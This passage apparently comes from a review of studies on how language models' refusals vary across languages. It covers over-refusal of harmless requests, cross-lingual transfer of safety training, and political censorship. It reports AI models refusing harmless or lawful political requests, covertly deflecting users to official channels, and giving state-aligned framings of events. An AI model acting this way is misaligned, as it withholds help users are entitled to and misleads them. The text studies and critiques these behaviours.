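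GPT-OSS was about as hard to misuse as Qwen but refused nine times as many requests labeled harmless, 31.8% of them. That figure needs some caution, because human raters disagreed with 35% of the "harmless" labels they checked. If the same share of the whole set is disputed, those requests could in principle account for every refusal. On a second set of prompts, GPT-OSS refused 45.1%, more than disputed labels alone could explain if they were also 35% of that set.

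All these prompts were single requests. *PowerBench* cites another study in which language significantly affected harmful output in longer conversations but not in replies to single requests, so tests like these may miss some differences.

### Training in one language and in many

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether a model that learns to refuse in one language also refuses in others. They started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other people had altered to rarely refuse. They then used *preference training*, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to give the better one. In every pair, the better reply was a refusal and the worse one gave harmful help.

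The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The six languages with more training text are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the six with less are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
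| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

English-only training carried over to other languages surprisingly well, but the paper concludes that it is not enough. The larger model's results support this. After English-only training, it answered 0.05% of harmful requests in English but 19.8% in Slovenian. However, the English set was a twelfth the size of the full 12-language set, so some of the improvement from adding languages may come from having more examples. The smaller model did better after English-only training, answering 2.5% of harmful requests on average across the 12 languages, compared with 3.5% after training on all 12. The paper's text nevertheless describes the full set as the best for both models.

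Training the smaller model on one language at a time gives a fairer comparison. When the paper's results are averaged over the 12 test languages, the model still answered 2.5% of harmful requests after training in English, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. The Latvian-trained model answered 35% of harmful requests in English. Refusals learned in English carried over to other languages much better than those learned in Latvian, perhaps because the original model was far better at English.

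#### Losing the user's language

The smaller model did well with English-only training, but the share of its replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Presumably, many of those users got their refusals in English. The larger model kept replying in the right language almost every time.

GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the existing models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, almost always replied to harmful requests with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This reply counts as a complete success on a safety score, but it gives a Latvian speaker who reads no English no explanation they can understand.

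#### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would also score a perfect 0% in the table above. Every good reply in the training pairs was a refusal, and the paper's main results do not cover refusals of harmless requests. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, but exam questions rarely look dangerous, so that test is unlikely to detect unnecessary refusals.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They first trained models on examples that included refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones, then added preference training on the models' own replies. The table shows averages across languages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

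| | Before | After examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| Apertus | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Apertus | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The models improved almost as much in languages that were absent from the training data as in those that were present. But Olmo ended up refusing seven times as many harmless requests as before, and all three models got worse at school mathematics. Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5, possibly because of the quality of the general training examples that the researchers mixed in.

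The disputed labels are a problem here too. If people would call a third of the "harmless" requests harmful, training a model to answer them may teach it to help when it should refuse. Part of the recovery in the last column could then be a loss of caution. Having people check the labels before training would be a better safeguard than adding more languages.

### Political questions

Some models answer political questions in one language and decline them in another. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of the answers counted as refusals were only statements that the model didn't know the person, which is different from declining to discuss them.

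In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked small open models 32 questions in English and 16 in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Hong Kong. The Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all the English questions in detail but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The paper reports three refusals out of 16 in one place and four in another.

All the Chinese questions were accusatory or worse, while half the English ones were milder. This difference can't explain GLM-Z1's refusals, because the model answered even the harsher questions in English. It could explain why Qwen3-8B's refusal rate doubled from 12.5% in English to 25% in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language, and the four in English might all have been among the harsher ones, which would make its refusal rate on those questions 25% as well.

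In a larger study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the refusal can change with the language. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, concerning China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign democracy. In Chinese, this gap was about 42 percentage points smaller.

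This overstates how much more helpful the Chinese replies were. About political requests, 23% of the replies in Chinese *deflected*, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would miss these replies, and a user might not realise that the model had declined to help. Counting deflections as unhelpful still left a difference between the languages.

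AI reviewers labelled the Chinese replies, and those labels are preliminary. Frank found that AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did. Even if all the English deflections were real and only a third of the Chinese ones were, deflection would still be about three and a half times as common in Chinese as in English.

A model can also answer the question but give the government's version of events, for example by describing detention facilities in Xinjiang as "vocational training centers". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, asked nine models, seven of them Chinese, about politically sensitive images and people. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds that a reply gave the government's version. If 10% of a model's English replies did so,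 for instance, about 25% of its Chinese ones would. The increase appeared in every model, including the two from outside China, so the Chinese text that models learn from may be partly responsible, along with their developers' choices.

Yang and colleagues found that explicit refusals became less common and this framing more common across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. A consistency test that recorded only whether a model answered would show the newer models improving. Detecting the remaining difference requires comparing the accounts of events in the Chinese and English answers.
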